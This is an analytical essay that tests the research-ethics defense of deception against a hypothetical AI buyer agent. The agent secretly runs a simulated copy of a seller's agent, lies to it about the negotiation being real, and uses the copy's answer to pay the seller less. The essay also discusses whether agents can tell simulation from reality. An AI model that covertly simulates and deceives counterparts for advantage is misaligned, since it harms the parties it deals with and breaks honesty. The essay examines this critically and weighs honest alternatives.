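# Whether the scientific defense of research deception covers deceiving a simulated opponent

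## The research defense and the case of the simulated opponent

Deception in research means giving subjects false or incomplete information about a study, usually because the truth would change the behavior that the scientists want to observe. Psychologists have used it to study obedience, conformity and the willingness to help in an emergency. Medical researchers use it to study the placebo effect, a change in a patient's condition caused by expectation rather than by a drug. The rules of research ethics allow deception only if the study needs it, the risk to the subjects is small, the knowledge has some public value, and the scientists tell the subjects the truth afterwards. The *research defense* is the claim that deceiving a subject is permissible under these conditions.

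Others besides scientists might make the same claim. An AI system that has to deal with another party could run a copy of that party, let the copy believe the encounter is real, and use what it learns from the copy when the real encounter comes. If a lie can wrong the copy, the system or the people behind it will need a justification, and the scientist's is the obvious one to use. Whether it fits depends on what the research defense permits and why.

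### The texts

In 1974 the US National Research Act created a national commission to work out ethical principles for research on human subjects. The commission issued the Belmont Report in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the official text on its web page *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission derived the duty to obtain informed consent from a principle it called respect for persons, under which subjects should have, as far as they are able, the "opportunity to choose what shall or shall not happen to them". It then considered studies that would lose their validity if the subjects knew some relevant fact.

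The commission set three conditions for these studies. Incomplete disclosure must be "truly necessary to accomplish the goals of the research". Subjects must face no undisclosed risk that is more than minimal, which in US regulation means roughly no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. Investigators must also have an adequate plan for giving subjects the results and, "when appropriate", for debriefing them. Debriefing means telling subjects afterwards about the deception and the reason for it, and letting them withdraw their data.

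The Belmont Report forbids investigators to hide a risk in order to win people's cooperation and requires them to answer direct questions about the research truthfully. They must also distinguish cases in which disclosure would ruin the research from those in which it "would simply inconvenience the investigator". The rule about direct questions fits poorly with any study that depends on a lie, and the report's phrase "incomplete disclosure" describes withholding information better than it describes lying. The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"*, which discusses three imagined experiments, nevertheless takes the phrase to cover outright deception as well.

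Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code governs deception in research. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reproduce it in full. Under part (a), psychologists may use deception only if they have determined that the study's "significant prospective scientific, educational, or applied value" justifies it and that no effective procedure without deception is feasible. Part (b) forbids deceiving people about research that the psychologists can reasonably expect to cause "physical pain or severe emotional distress". Under part (c), psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the subject's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let subjects withdraw their data. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, counts four conditions, because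 part (a) requires both that the study be valuable and that there be no honest way of doing it.

The two texts offer somewhat different defenses. The commission's three conditions don't mention the worth of the study, as the Online Ethics Center commentary points out, whereas the APA's standard begins with it. The limits on harm differ too. An experiment that caused its subjects an hour of considerable but not severe distress could meet the APA's standard and fail the commission's conditions. The commentary discusses a roughly similar case, an experiment on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The commentator judges that the subjects' distress puts the experiment outside the Belmont conditions, but argues that the possible benefit to society is so large that someone ought to weigh it against the distress. Standard 8.07 leaves less room for this argument than one might expect, because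 it makes value an additional requirement and doesn't allow it to justify severe distress.

The American Psychological Association (APA) is revising its code. Standard 7.06 of the draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would forbid deception unless the value of the research "cannot be achieved through non-deceptive methods". The draft keeps the limit on pain and distress, the prompt explanation and the right to withdraw data. It drops the word "significant", which arguably weakens the requirement that the research be worth the deception. The program for the August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, still announced a session on the "current draft", so Standard 8.07 remains the better guide to what psychologists have agreed to.

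### Salt water as a drug

A study of asthma patients, which Miller and colleagues discuss, illustrates the defense. The investigators had patients inhale saline, salt water with no active ingredient. They described it once as a substance that tightens the airways and once as a drug that opens them. They then measured how much air each patient could force out in one second, and compared patients who had scored as highly suggestible on a rating scale with those who had scored as resistant to suggestion.

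Pharmacy Times (2004) reported that five of the eight highly suggestible patients had a temporary decline in lung function after being told the saline would make them wheeze, compared with one of the resistant patients. When they were told it was a helpful drug, only one highly suggestible patient and no resistant patients showed a change. These numbers are small, but the decline after a suggestion of wheezing is well established. According to the review *Airway responsiveness to psychological processes in asthma and health*, experiments of this design have fairly consistently found clinically significant narrowing of the airways in 20 to 40 percent of asthma patients.

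The investigators were measuring the effect of a belief. A patient who knew that the canister held salt water would not have had the belief, and there would have been nothing to measure. So the argument that the deception was necessary is about as strong as such an argument can be. The investigators truthfully told the patients by telephone that the study concerned how asthma medications produce their benefits, and whether describing a medication's possible effects changes the response to it. They did not say that the study would involve placebos, and they debriefed the patients at the end. They also reported that every patient had given informed consent, which Miller and colleagues find puzzling, since nothing indicates that anyone had mentioned deception to the patients beforehand.

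### Why deception needs a defense at all

The core of the objection is that people cannot turn down a study if they don't know what it involves, and this holds even if the study does no harm. Miller and colleagues argue that deception infringes people's right to decide about taking part on the basis of full information, and that it may draw in people who would have declined if they had known. Um gives the example of someone who signs up for a test of cognitive ability that is really a test of how readily she cheats. She might have strongly objected to being tested for cheating, even if she had no objection to a test of ability, but the researchers never asked her.

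Subjects can consent to most other burdens of research once they know what is involved, as a patient can agree to a biopsy after hearing exactly what the doctor will cut. Um observes that nobody can agree to a particular lie in this way, because knowing about the lie usually defeats it. The researcher also cannot undo the deception later, or know whether the subject would have agreed to it if asked. Um compares deception to taking someone's money, which is borrowing with permission and stealing without it. The only difference is whether the owner had a chance to refuse. Payment afterwards may make up for a harm, but Um denies that it cancels the wrong of bypassing the person's decision.

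Miller and colleagues argue that a polite lie is for the good of the person who hears it, while the deceived research subject serves "the benefit of science and society in general". One might object that people deceive each other all the time and mostly think nothing of it, and the paper quotes Clifford Nass, a professor of communication, who remarked that teaching children to be polite is teaching them to deceive. But the distinction matters in another study the paper describes, in which thirteen women with irritable bowel syndrome underwent painful stretching of the rectum and the investigators told them that a surgical lubricant was a proven painkiller. Whatever the study yielded, the false description was not for the women's benefit, even though the doctor who carried out the study was the one they normally consulted.

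This is why the research defense does not deny that the subject has lost something she had a claim to. On Um's account, weightier considerations, such as saving an innocent life or making an urgent medical discovery, can override the right not to be deceived. The defense offers considerations of this kind and limits what the subject has to bear for them. Miller and colleagues think it still falls short, because even when a study meets all the APA's conditions, the subject has no choice about being deceived. They recommend *authorized deception*, in which subjects agree beforehand to be misled without being told what the deception will be.

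### Predicting an opponent by running a copy

People who bargain, or who must decide whether to trust someone, want to predict what the other side will do so that they can choose their own best move. This *strategic prediction* is largely guesswork between humans, but it can sometimes be reliable with AI agents, because an agent's source code determines its behavior. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions that one can exploit this by reading the code and reasoning about it, or by running a copy of the AI in a simulated environment. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) states that running copies requires someone to be able to reproduce the agent's computation faithfully, and that if the simulation is good enough, the agent will not be able to distinguish it from reality.

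Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out what happens to a game when one player has this power. In their model the simulator has one extra option. It can pay a cost *c*, learn the move *b* that the other player is going to make, and play its best reply to *b*. Its payoff is then

max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*) − *c*,

where *a* ranges over the simulator's own moves and *u* is what the simulator gets from a pair of moves. Their main example has an investor, Alice, with $100,000 in savings, and a company, Bobble, whose AI could manage the money. If the AI behaves, the two sides share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes everything. Alice therefore stays away. Bobble then shows her part of the AI's code, so that for $7,000 she can have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox and see which it is. The three authors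 call one assumption crucial: the AI does not learn whether it has been simulated, or else cannot act on the knowledge.

In this story, both Alice and Bobble benefit from the simulation. In one equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, Bobble's AI cheats only 7 percent of the time and Alice runs the simulation five times out of six. On average, she is $16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble is $25,000 better off. Bobble also gave her the code because it wanted her trust. But Kovařík and colleagues also prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation benefits only the simulator, and haggling over a price is largely zero-sum.

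### The buyer, the seller and the copy

A bargaining case will therefore test the research defense harder than Alice's case does. A buyer wants a good that is worth $110,000 to her. The seller has a *reservation price*, the lowest price he will accept. The buyer knows that it is either $60,000 or $80,000 and has no reason to think either is more likely. Each side has an AI agent bargaining for it, and the buyer's agent has obtained the code of the seller's agent.

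The buyer's AI is the *predictor*. It makes a *copy* of the seller's agent and places it in a simulated negotiation. For simplicity, suppose the seller's agent accepts any offer that reaches its reservation price. The predictor offers the copy $60,000 and, if the copy refuses, raises the offer to $80,000, which the copy accepts. The predictor records the lowest offer the copy accepted and ends the *run*, which is one execution of the simulation from the start of the copy's encounter to its end. It then approaches the *original*, the agent that actually acts for the seller, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the recorded price.

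Throughout the run, the copy believes that it is selling something to a buyer who will pay if the copy accepts, and that its principal will receive the money. None of this is true, and the predictor has set up the run so that the copy cannot find out.

The Online Ethics Center commentary describes the psychologist Joan Sieber's ranking of research deception by how much choice it leaves the subject. At the mild end, patients know that they will get either a drug or a placebo and agree not to know which. The asthma study belongs further along, among studies whose subjects agree to take part but receive a false account of the study. At the far end, people do not know that they are in a study, as when researchers stage an incident in the street and watch the passers-by. The copy belongs in this last group because it does not know that it is in a study and has not agreed to anything.

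### Whether there is anyone to wrong

Whether the copy has an inner life matters to the ethical question but not to the game theory. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* uses "AI agent" loosely, for any decision-making system that can run on a computer. A research defense is a response to the charge of having wronged somebody, and an economist who feeds false prices into a spreadsheet faces no such charge.

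The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases in which an AI's own thinking does moral harm, for example because it contains conscious beings who suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, describes several ways this might happen, including prediction. An AI under pressure to predict people accurately will build detailed models of them, and a model may be detailed enough to be a person itself. An efficient AI would probably not simulate any one person exactly, but Yudkowsky doubts that this removes the danger, since a model that leaves many parts of a mind abstract could still compute the rest in enough detail for consciousness. The model only has to be a person, not the same person it represents. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that such a model will be a model of someone who does not believe he is a model. If so, the false belief that the buyer's AI relies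 on is already part of an accurate prediction, and the AI does not need to tell a separate lie to create it.

Nobody has a test that settles which programs are persons. Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a weaker test, a "nonperson predicate", which would certify some programs as definitely not persons and return "don't know" for all the rest. He expects even this to be very hard to find, and he warns that being unable to tell whether a model is a person does not show that it isn't one.

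David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues in *Reality+* that simulated people can have full moral status, meaning that their welfare counts as other people's does. In one of his cases, an intelligence agency creates simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them to learn how human beings react to torture. Chalmers thinks this is horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and harmless if they are not. To support this, he imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver steers it into five "zombies", near-duplicates of human beings that have no experience at all. Most people he has polled would steer into the zombies. He concludes that consciousness is what gives a being moral status, although he admits that his intuition wavers when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies.

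The other premise is that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the brain. If both premises hold, simulated humans have the same moral status as ordinary ones, and it is wrong to kill five of them to save one person outside the simulation. Chalmers considers the reply that short simulations count for less because they do not last. This reply matters here because the copy's run may be very brief, but Chalmers finds it somewhat implausible. He points out that people who discovered they were living in a simulation would hardly accept such reasons from the beings who ran it.

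The opposing view of the buyer's AI depends on the same premise about consciousness. If the copy isn't conscious and never will be, then on Chalmers's account it has no moral status and the predictor may treat it as an object. The ethicist Peter Singer, whom Chalmers quotes, has a stricter requirement, holding that a being incapable of suffering or enjoyment has no interests to take into account. The difference could matter a good deal for software, because an agent with a rich conscious life but no pleasure or pain would have no claims on Singer's view, while for Chalmers it would matter about as much as a human being.

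Chalmers's argument is about simulated human brains, and the seller's agent may be nothing like one, so the argument applies only in a limited way. If an exact simulation preserves whatever consciousness the original has, anyone who thinks the seller's agent matters morally has reason to think the copy does too. The argument doesn't settle whether the seller's agent matters.

The comparison below between the scientist and the buyer's AI assumes that the copy is conscious, or has whatever else it takes for a deception to wrong it. Without this assumption, the comparison would have no point. It applies the conditions of the research defense to both cases.

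| Condition | The asthma study | The buyer's AI and the copy |
|---|---|---|
| The deception is necessary | The investigators wanted to measure what a belief about the inhaled solution does to the airways. Patients who knew that it was saline would not have had the belief. | The predictor wants to know which offer the seller's agent accepts in a real negotiation. The copy takes the simulated negotiation for a real one. |
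| The risk is small | Some patients had a temporary decline in lung function, among them five of the eight who were highly suggestible. | The copy bargains over a sale that it believes to be real. The predictor then ends the run. |
| The knowledge has value | The investigators learned how suggestion affects breathing in people with asthma, and published the findings in a medical journal. | The predictor learns one seller's reservation price, for use by one buyer. |
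| Debriefing follows | The investigators debriefed the patients at the end of the experiment. | The run ends once the predictor has the price. The predictor tells the copy nothing. |

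## Whether the prediction requires deception

The investigators in the asthma study had to hide the salt water to get their result, and the buyer could argue that her AI had to hide the simulation to get hers. But calling a deception necessary involves three claims: the subject would have acted differently if she had known the truth, no honest method would have produced the same finding, and the finding serves an aim that can justify a lie. The first claim can be true without the second, because researchers can sometimes find an honest way to study people who would react to the truth. The third needs its own defense, because a swindler also needs to lie to get what he wants, and his aim doesn't justify it.

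### How psychologists show that a deception was necessary

People who know they are in an experiment try to work out its purpose, and their conclusions affect what they do. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) discusses the cues that suggest to subjects what the experimenter expects. He had named these cues "demand characteristics" ten years earlier. In one of his studies, subjects picked up a poisonous snake and took a penny out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands. They had correctly guessed that someone had taken precautions. An investigator who treated this as evidence of how people respond to dangerous orders in ordinary life would have been wrong.

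Orne also studied how an informed subject's wishes affect the results. He and Gustafson told some students that lie detectors fail only on psychopaths and habitual liars, and told others that highly intelligent, mature people can beat them. The first group wanted the machine to catch them, and the second wanted to fool it. Each student drew a numbered card and kept the number secret while the machine recorded the skin's electrical response. The experimenters then told a random half of each group that the machine had caught them, and told the rest that they had fooled it. In the next round, students who had not got what they wanted gave larger responses and were easier to detect, so the same news had opposite effects on the two groups.

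Greenspan and Loftus (2022) argue that researchers could not observe the true effects of false information if participants knew about it before the study began.

To show that no honest method would work, researchers have to look for one. Kimmel (2011), in *Deception in psychological research*, says psychologists should rule out every alternative before they deceive anyone. He sees no indication of how often they do so, and ethics boards do not seem to ask for a record of it. He also suggests a way to find out how much deception a study needs. The researcher asks people in a trial run what they think is happening. If they have not guessed, the researcher tries a less deceptive version, and repeats this until only the minimum necessary deception is left.

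Honest substitutes for deception have a mixed record. Psychologists have told people what a study is about and asked them to behave as if they were taking part, but this role playing has only sometimes reproduced the original results. The psychologist Haruki Sakai concluded that role playing does not predict how far people conform to a group, but that asking people how a typical person would behave does. Kimmel mentions that some researchers lower people's mood by falsely telling them they lack some skill, when they could instead ask them to write about a sad experience.

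In other cases the honest method yields less information. Miller and colleagues describe the "balanced placebo design", in which investigators tell some subjects they are getting a drug and others they are getting a placebo, then give some of each group the drug and the rest the placebo. Two of the four resulting groups have been told something false. The design separates the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it, and shows how the two interact. Investigators can instead compare patients who know they are receiving a drug with patients who receive it without knowing, but Miller and colleagues say this comparison does not allow a rigorous test of the interaction.

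Whether deception is necessary also depends on the researcher's aim, and almost any lie is necessary if the aim is described narrowly enough. In *Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, the experimenters had people read about the power of placebos, told them that a placebo can work if they believe it will, and gave them a saline nasal spray. The spray reduced their distress. So a researcher who wants to relieve distress with a placebo may not need to lie, but one who wants to know what happens to people who think they have inhaled a drug still does.

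The aim therefore needs its own defense. Miller and colleagues want an independent committee to determine in advance that the method requires deception and that the study is valuable enough to justify its risks. Kimmel notes that the ethics codes have a weakness here, because the person who predicts a procedure's harm also has a stake in getting it approved. The buyer has the same conflict of interest, and no committee reviews the buyer's decision.

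### Warning people that they may be deceived

Even if a study depends on a lie, the researchers may not need to hide that they sometimes lie. Miller and colleagues describe two of the several experiments that have tested this. Holmes and Bennett (1974) told psychology students that they would receive between two and eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. No shocks followed. The experimenters had told one group beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception to get unbiased responses. This group's reported anxiety, pulse and breathing did not differ from those of students who had heard nothing about deception.

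Wiener and Erker (1986) gave 68 psychology students summaries of a real rape trial and asked how responsible the defendant and the complainant were. Some students heard the true verdict and others a false one. Half had read in the consent form that "you may be purposefully misinformed". This warning made no difference to their judgments.

Miller and colleagues point out that both findings have the same weakness. Psychology students often know that psychologists deceive people, so the students who received no warning may have been suspicious anyway. Holmes and Bennett's warning was also mild, since they told students only that a few experiments involve deception, not whether this one did.

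Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, used a stronger warning. They put an ordinary moisturizer on the arms of 40 adults, most of them young, and described it as a new anesthetic called Alevocaine. To make it seem to work, they secretly lowered the heat they applied to that patch of skin. They then applied equal heat to the "anesthetic" and to a control cream, and compared the pain ratings. Some participants had read a warning that the investigators had "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". The false anesthetic reduced their pain by 1.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.40 points for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people and such varied ratings, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

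The best answer to the worry about students is *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception* (Gogtay, Kuyare et al., 2020), which enrolled 222 patients at a Mumbai hospital who needed a wisdom tooth removed. Everyone received the same painkiller, which the researchers labeled "expensive" for some patients and "inexpensive" for others. About half the patients had read that the researchers would deceive them in some way. Warned and unwarned patients reported similar pain.

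This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the price label did not affect pain in either group, so there was no effect for the warning to remove. The label did affect how many patients took an additional painkiller, but only among those who had been warned. In that group, 30.4 percent of patients given the "inexpensive" drug took one, compared with 12.5 percent of those given the "expensive" drug. Among unwarned patients, the figures were 30 and 34.5 percent. Gogtay and colleagues conclude that authorized deception "may not be truly sterile". The result could be due to chance, since this was a secondary measure and only just reached significance, but it is a hint that a warning can change what an experiment measures.

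These experiments don't show that the buyer's AI could safely warn the copy. The subjects learned that the researchers might lie about something but still had to guess what, while a copy told that it may be in a simulation knows exactly what the lie would have been. The subjects also had nothing to gain by changing their answers, since heat hurts just as much after a warning. A seller's agent that learns about the simulation has a good reason to behave differently.

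### What the copy would do if it knew

Suppose the copy knows it is a copy and cares only about how much money its principal receives. Accepting a low offer then earns nothing, because no sale takes place. The predictor will also record the answer and make the same low offer to the original, so the copy should refuse.

An informed copy would act differently, but for a different reason than Orne's subjects. Orne found that most volunteers want to be good subjects and hope the experiment works. The copy wants the predictor to fail, so it is more like a criminal suspect facing a lie detector than a student volunteer.

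The prediction may not require deception. If the seller's agent stores its reservation price as a number in its code, the predictor can look it up. This may be a breach of confidence, but it deceives nobody, and the predictor gets the whole advantage without running the agent. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* states that its results also hold for other forms of prediction, so reading the code instead of running it may make little difference to the strategy. The choice still matters a great deal to the simulated copy, because the copy exists only if the predictor runs it.

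The buyer could also bargain with the original agent in the ordinary way, starting with a low offer and raising it after a refusal. An agent that accepts the first offer to reach its reservation price would reveal that price by accepting, so nobody would need to simulate it. Simulation becomes attractive when the agent is shrewd enough to hold out for more and too complicated for anyone to read. For such an agent, the remaining alternative to deception is to run the copy and tell it the truth, or as much of the truth as it can hear without spoiling the prediction.

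### Saying that one of several things is true

Um proposes a way of doing this in research, which he calls *disjunctive informing*. In some placebo studies, researchers tell everyone that they will receive a real drug and then give half of them sugar pills. Um would instead have researchers say that the pill may be either active medication or a sugar pill, and ask subjects whether they will take it on those terms. Subjects can then consider whether they would mind either possibility. The researchers have not lied or tried to make anyone believe something they think is false.

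Some would still call this deception. According to *Deception in Experiments*, most researchers agree that withholding information is not necessarily deceptive, and the economist Hey sharply distinguishes not telling subjects something from telling them something untrue. But Kimmel counts purposeful withholding as "passive deception". Even on his view, a subject who knows both possibilities has much less to complain about than one who has been told a false story.

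Um expects that disjunctive information will make no difference to what subjects believe about the treatment, so the results will stay valid. *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* reports an experiment in which people who were certain of getting the painkiller remifentanil felt no more relief from it than people who thought they had a 50 percent chance of getting it. But Um may be too optimistic, because the paper also cites a study of patients recovering from surgery who received a placebo on top of a real painkiller. Those who thought they were certain to get the extra drug asked for less of the real one than those who thought the chance was even. The odds a subject hears can therefore matter, at least with placebos, which is the case Um had in mind. He accepts that his method may spoil some kinds of study, including those whose subjects, like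 the copy, do not know that they are in one.

Experimental economists have found a way to study strategic choices without deceiving subjects. Most of them refuse to use deception, partly because they fear that future subjects will stop believing what they are told. *Control Without Deception* (Bardsley, 2001) studied how people's contributions to a common pot depend on what others contribute. Weimann had earlier studied this by lying to subjects about the other contributions. Bardsley instead gave subjects a series of scenarios, most of them fictitious, any of which could have been the real one as far as they could tell. This design, the Conditional Information Lottery, produced results similar to Weimann's.

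The buyer's AI could similarly tell every agent it bargains with, "I run copies of the agents I deal with, and you may be a copy. I say this to copies and originals alike." This would be true whoever heard it. The copy would know what kind of situation it was in, and would be unaware only of whether it was the copy or the original.

Bardsley's subjects, however, could safely treat each scenario as real, because a choice made in a fictitious scenario could not hurt them in the real one. The copy lacks that safety, since the original gets a low offer if the copy accepts one. Bardsley could tell his subjects the truth without changing their behavior because he had no plans to use their answers against them.

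### Simulations inside simulations

Agents can also bargain with each other when they fully understand how the simulation works, and *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* sets out the mathematics. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

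Suppose first that a device simulates the two agents playing the game once and shows them the result before they play for real. An agent that has watched a simulation knows it is not inside one, so its move can no longer influence anyone, and it defects. The only equilibrium outcome is that both defect.

The three authors therefore let the simulated agents use the device as well. The real agents ask for a simulation, the agents inside it ask for one of their own, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device won't run one. Without this, the chain would never end. The pair that gets no simulation must act at once. The pair one level up sees what they did and then acts, and this continues upward until the real agents have seen the whole series and make the only moves that count. At 1 percent, the device runs 99 nested simulations on average.

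From the inside, this is very much like playing the same game again and again. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. If *p* is the chance that the device agrees to run a simulation, the chance that exactly *t* simulations come before the real move is

*p*^*t* (1 − *p*).

If a game continues after each round with probability *p*, players reach the round that follows *t* earlier ones with probability *p*ᵗ. In an infinitely repeated game in which players discount each later round by a factor of *p*, the payoff from that round has the same weight. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same expected payoff in both games, so what game theorists have proved about infinitely repeated games with discounting also applies to games that end at random.

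Cooperation is then possible. Each agent can cooperate if it has no simulations to watch or if the other agent has cooperated in every simulation it has seen, and otherwise defect. However many simulations an agent has watched, the chance that it is the real one is only 1 percent. Defecting brings an immediate gain only if it is. Otherwise, agents higher up see the defection and defect too, which leaves the real agents worse off. Repetition also permits unfair arrangements. For example, one agent might force the other to accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

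None of these agents is told anything false. They know how the device works and that they are probably simulated. But the honest method uses more copies, an average of 99 pairs compared with the single copy that the buyer's AI runs. Anyone who worries about what happens to copies may count this against the method.

All this depends on the agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. One might object that this is impossible, perhaps because consciousness cannot be simulated and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. The authors reply that an AI agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, and that a simulation can in principle supply the same bits.

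They take the practical difficulty more seriously. In their easiest case, two donors each want to give to a charity if the other does. Each submits a program that reads the results of the nested simulations as a list of numbers and returns a sum of up to $100,000. A trusted third party runs the programs and pays out the amounts the real pair returns. If the third party's computer is secure, neither program can detect whether it is the real one. But if the agents had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing replica of the bank. The authors think the difficulty probably rises sharply as agents have more contact with the world.

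A seller's agent that only reads prices and answers yes or no is close to the donors' programs. If it can write to its principal, or check whether a deposit has arrived, it is closer to the agent with the bank account. An honest simulation must be as hard for the copy to recognize as a dishonest one, and telling the truth adds only two sentences, so the predictor cannot claim that lying is technically easier.

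### Refusing $61,000

Those sentences could cost the buyer money. An agent gains nothing by selling at exactly its reservation price, so suppose the low offer is $61,000 instead of $60,000, and the seller's true reservation price is $60,000. If the agent's policy is to accept $61,000, the copy accepts it, the predictor offers the original the same amount, and the original earns $1,000. If its policy is to refuse, the copy refuses. A buyer who takes the refusal at face value concludes that the reservation price is $80,000 and offers that amount, so the original earns $20,000.

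An agent that is unsure whether it is the copy can calculate how much doubt it needs. Let *s* be the chance that it is the copy. If it is real, refusing costs its principal $1,000. If it is the copy, refusing gains its principal $19,000, the difference between the two outcomes above. Refusing is the better choice when

19,000 *s* > 1,000 (1 − *s*),

which is to say when *s* is more than 5 percent. The predictor therefore has very little room for honesty. A modest suspicion is enough to make the agent refuse, and the two truthful sentences would create far more than that.

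This suggests an argument that the buyer needs concealment only to gain an advantage, not to learn the seller's reservation price. Suppose she wanted only to know that price. She could let a machine draw a price at random between $50,000 and $110,000, and agree to buy at that price if it was at least as high as a figure the seller's agent had named beforehand. An agent with a reservation price of $60,000 that named $80,000 would risk losing a sale at $70,000. If it named less than $60,000, it would risk selling at a loss. Its best policy is to name its true price. The buyer would learn the reservation price without lying to anyone or running a copy, but she could not use it to pay less, because the machine would already have set the sale price.

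She wanted the information before making an offer only because she meant to base the offer on it. Without a simulation, her best single offer is $80,000, which both kinds of seller accept and which leaves her with $30,000. Offering $61,000 would earn her $49,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $24,500 on average. Secretly running the simulation raises her average to $39,500, because she can offer $61,000 when the seller would accept it and $80,000 when the seller wouldn't. The additional $9,500 comes from the seller, who loses that amount on average.

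A scientist would raise a different objection, that studying a warned agent is not the same as studying an unwarned one. This is a serious objection in psychology, because researchers want to know how people behave in daily life, where nobody has warned them. Orne worried most about experiments whose demand characteristics have no counterpart in the situation the investigator wants to understand. The buyer's AI, however, needs to predict only one agent, and it can decide what to tell that agent. If it tells the copy and the original the same thing, a warned copy is an accurate model of a warned original. When the copy refuses $61,000, the buyer's AI learns that the original would refuse it too, which is a correct strategic prediction even if the buyer hoped for a different one.

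The objection still has some force, because only an unwarned copy shows how an unwarned agent behaves, and somebody might want to know this for its own sake. The argument is also limited, because the honest run shows what the original will do but no longer shows its reservation price. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* describes a similar case, in which a robot's owner expects the other player to inspect it and so has it cooperate just often enough to be worth trusting. The other player learns the robot's exact strategy but gains too little from knowing it to justify the inspection.

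The original will refuse $61,000 if the copy did, because it has heard the same words, sees the same offer and will follow the same policy. A shrewder buyer might still discount the copy's refusal, knowing that an agent with a reservation price of $60,000 has reason to refuse $61,000. If both kinds of seller refuse, she has learned nothing about the reservation price, and with even odds her best offer is still $80,000. She would be tempted to offer $61,000 only if she thought the seller with the lower reservation price was more than about 61 percent likely. At 70 percent, for example, she would expect to earn $34,300 from that offer if that seller accepted it, but the original would refuse.

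Discounting would work if the original could tell that it was real. Like the agents that have watched a single simulation, it would then know that its own move is the last, and it would accept $61,000, since $1,000 is better than nothing. For the original to know this, the buyer's AI would have to tell it that it was not a copy. But the AI has told the copy that copies and originals hear the same thing, and telling the original otherwise would make that statement a lie.

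## How much risk a simulated subject bears

Even if the buyer could show that her AI had to hide the simulation, the research defense would still limit what the copy may go through. The Belmont conditions rule out hidden risks that are more than minimal. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* mentions that in human research, investigators may sometimes modify or waive informed consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk.

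US federal regulations, which the University of Nevada, Reno quotes in *351. Research Risks* (2026), say a study poses minimal risk if "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" are no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The university gives the example of drawing a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a checkup.

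Under guidance from the US National Science Foundation, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude, or how bad the harm would be. The guidance lists duration, intensity and reversibility among the things to consider. A small chance of a terrible harm can therefore count as much as a certain but slight one.

The comparison with daily life is harder to define because lives differ. CTSpedia asks whether the regulation means the lives of healthy people or those of the people in the study. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy takes an "absolute" approach, using one standard for everybody. The choice matters in the asthma study because many asthma patients ordinarily have trouble breathing. A temporary decline in lung function might count as minimal if their own lives set the standard, but it is much less likely to if the standard is a healthy person's daily life.

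### What deceived people report

Most people don't seem to mind the usual deceptions much. In *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, Smith and Richardson (1983) surveyed 464 students about experiments they had taken part in. Deceived students rated the experience more positively than the others did. *Ethical Concerns in Social Psychological Research*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes a study in which some subjects were deliberately insulted. The insulted subjects said they had learned more and had a better time than the control group. In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013) found that false instructions and false feedback did not harm people's mood or their trust in researchers, but unprofessional behavior by the experimenter did.

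Some participants do resent deception, however. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, asked 1,209 online workers whether they would allow researchers to lie about the purpose of a study, and 78 percent would. But when the workers could earn money by correctly predicting other workers' views, they predicted much less tolerance. Among the 132 who had never experienced deception in a study, 31 percent expected to lose trust in researchers if it happened to them. The workers worried most about false feedback about themselves and about measurements they did not know of, such as secret filming. The second worry applies to the simulated subject, which does not know that anyone is measuring it.

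The human study closest to the copy's situation may be *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*. Its 38 participants made risky choices about money and believed that some of the winnings would go to other people. One of those people, a stranger, did not exist. The copy likewise believes that its principal will receive money. Only one participant knew about the deception beforehand, and five others had suspicions. The researchers report anecdotally that nobody expressed distress.

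None of these studies could rule out rare cases of serious harm. If one person in 1,000 were seriously distressed, a study of 38 people would have about a 96 percent chance of including no such person. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 participants without a case to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for an experiment with 38 subjects, but it does for software that someone can run thousands of times.

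### A subject with no daily life

The regulatory standard measures a study's risks against those of daily life and routine examinations. The predictor creates the copy for one bargaining session, so the copy has neither, though it may remember the original's past. Applying the standard to the copy therefore requires a baseline from someone else's life.

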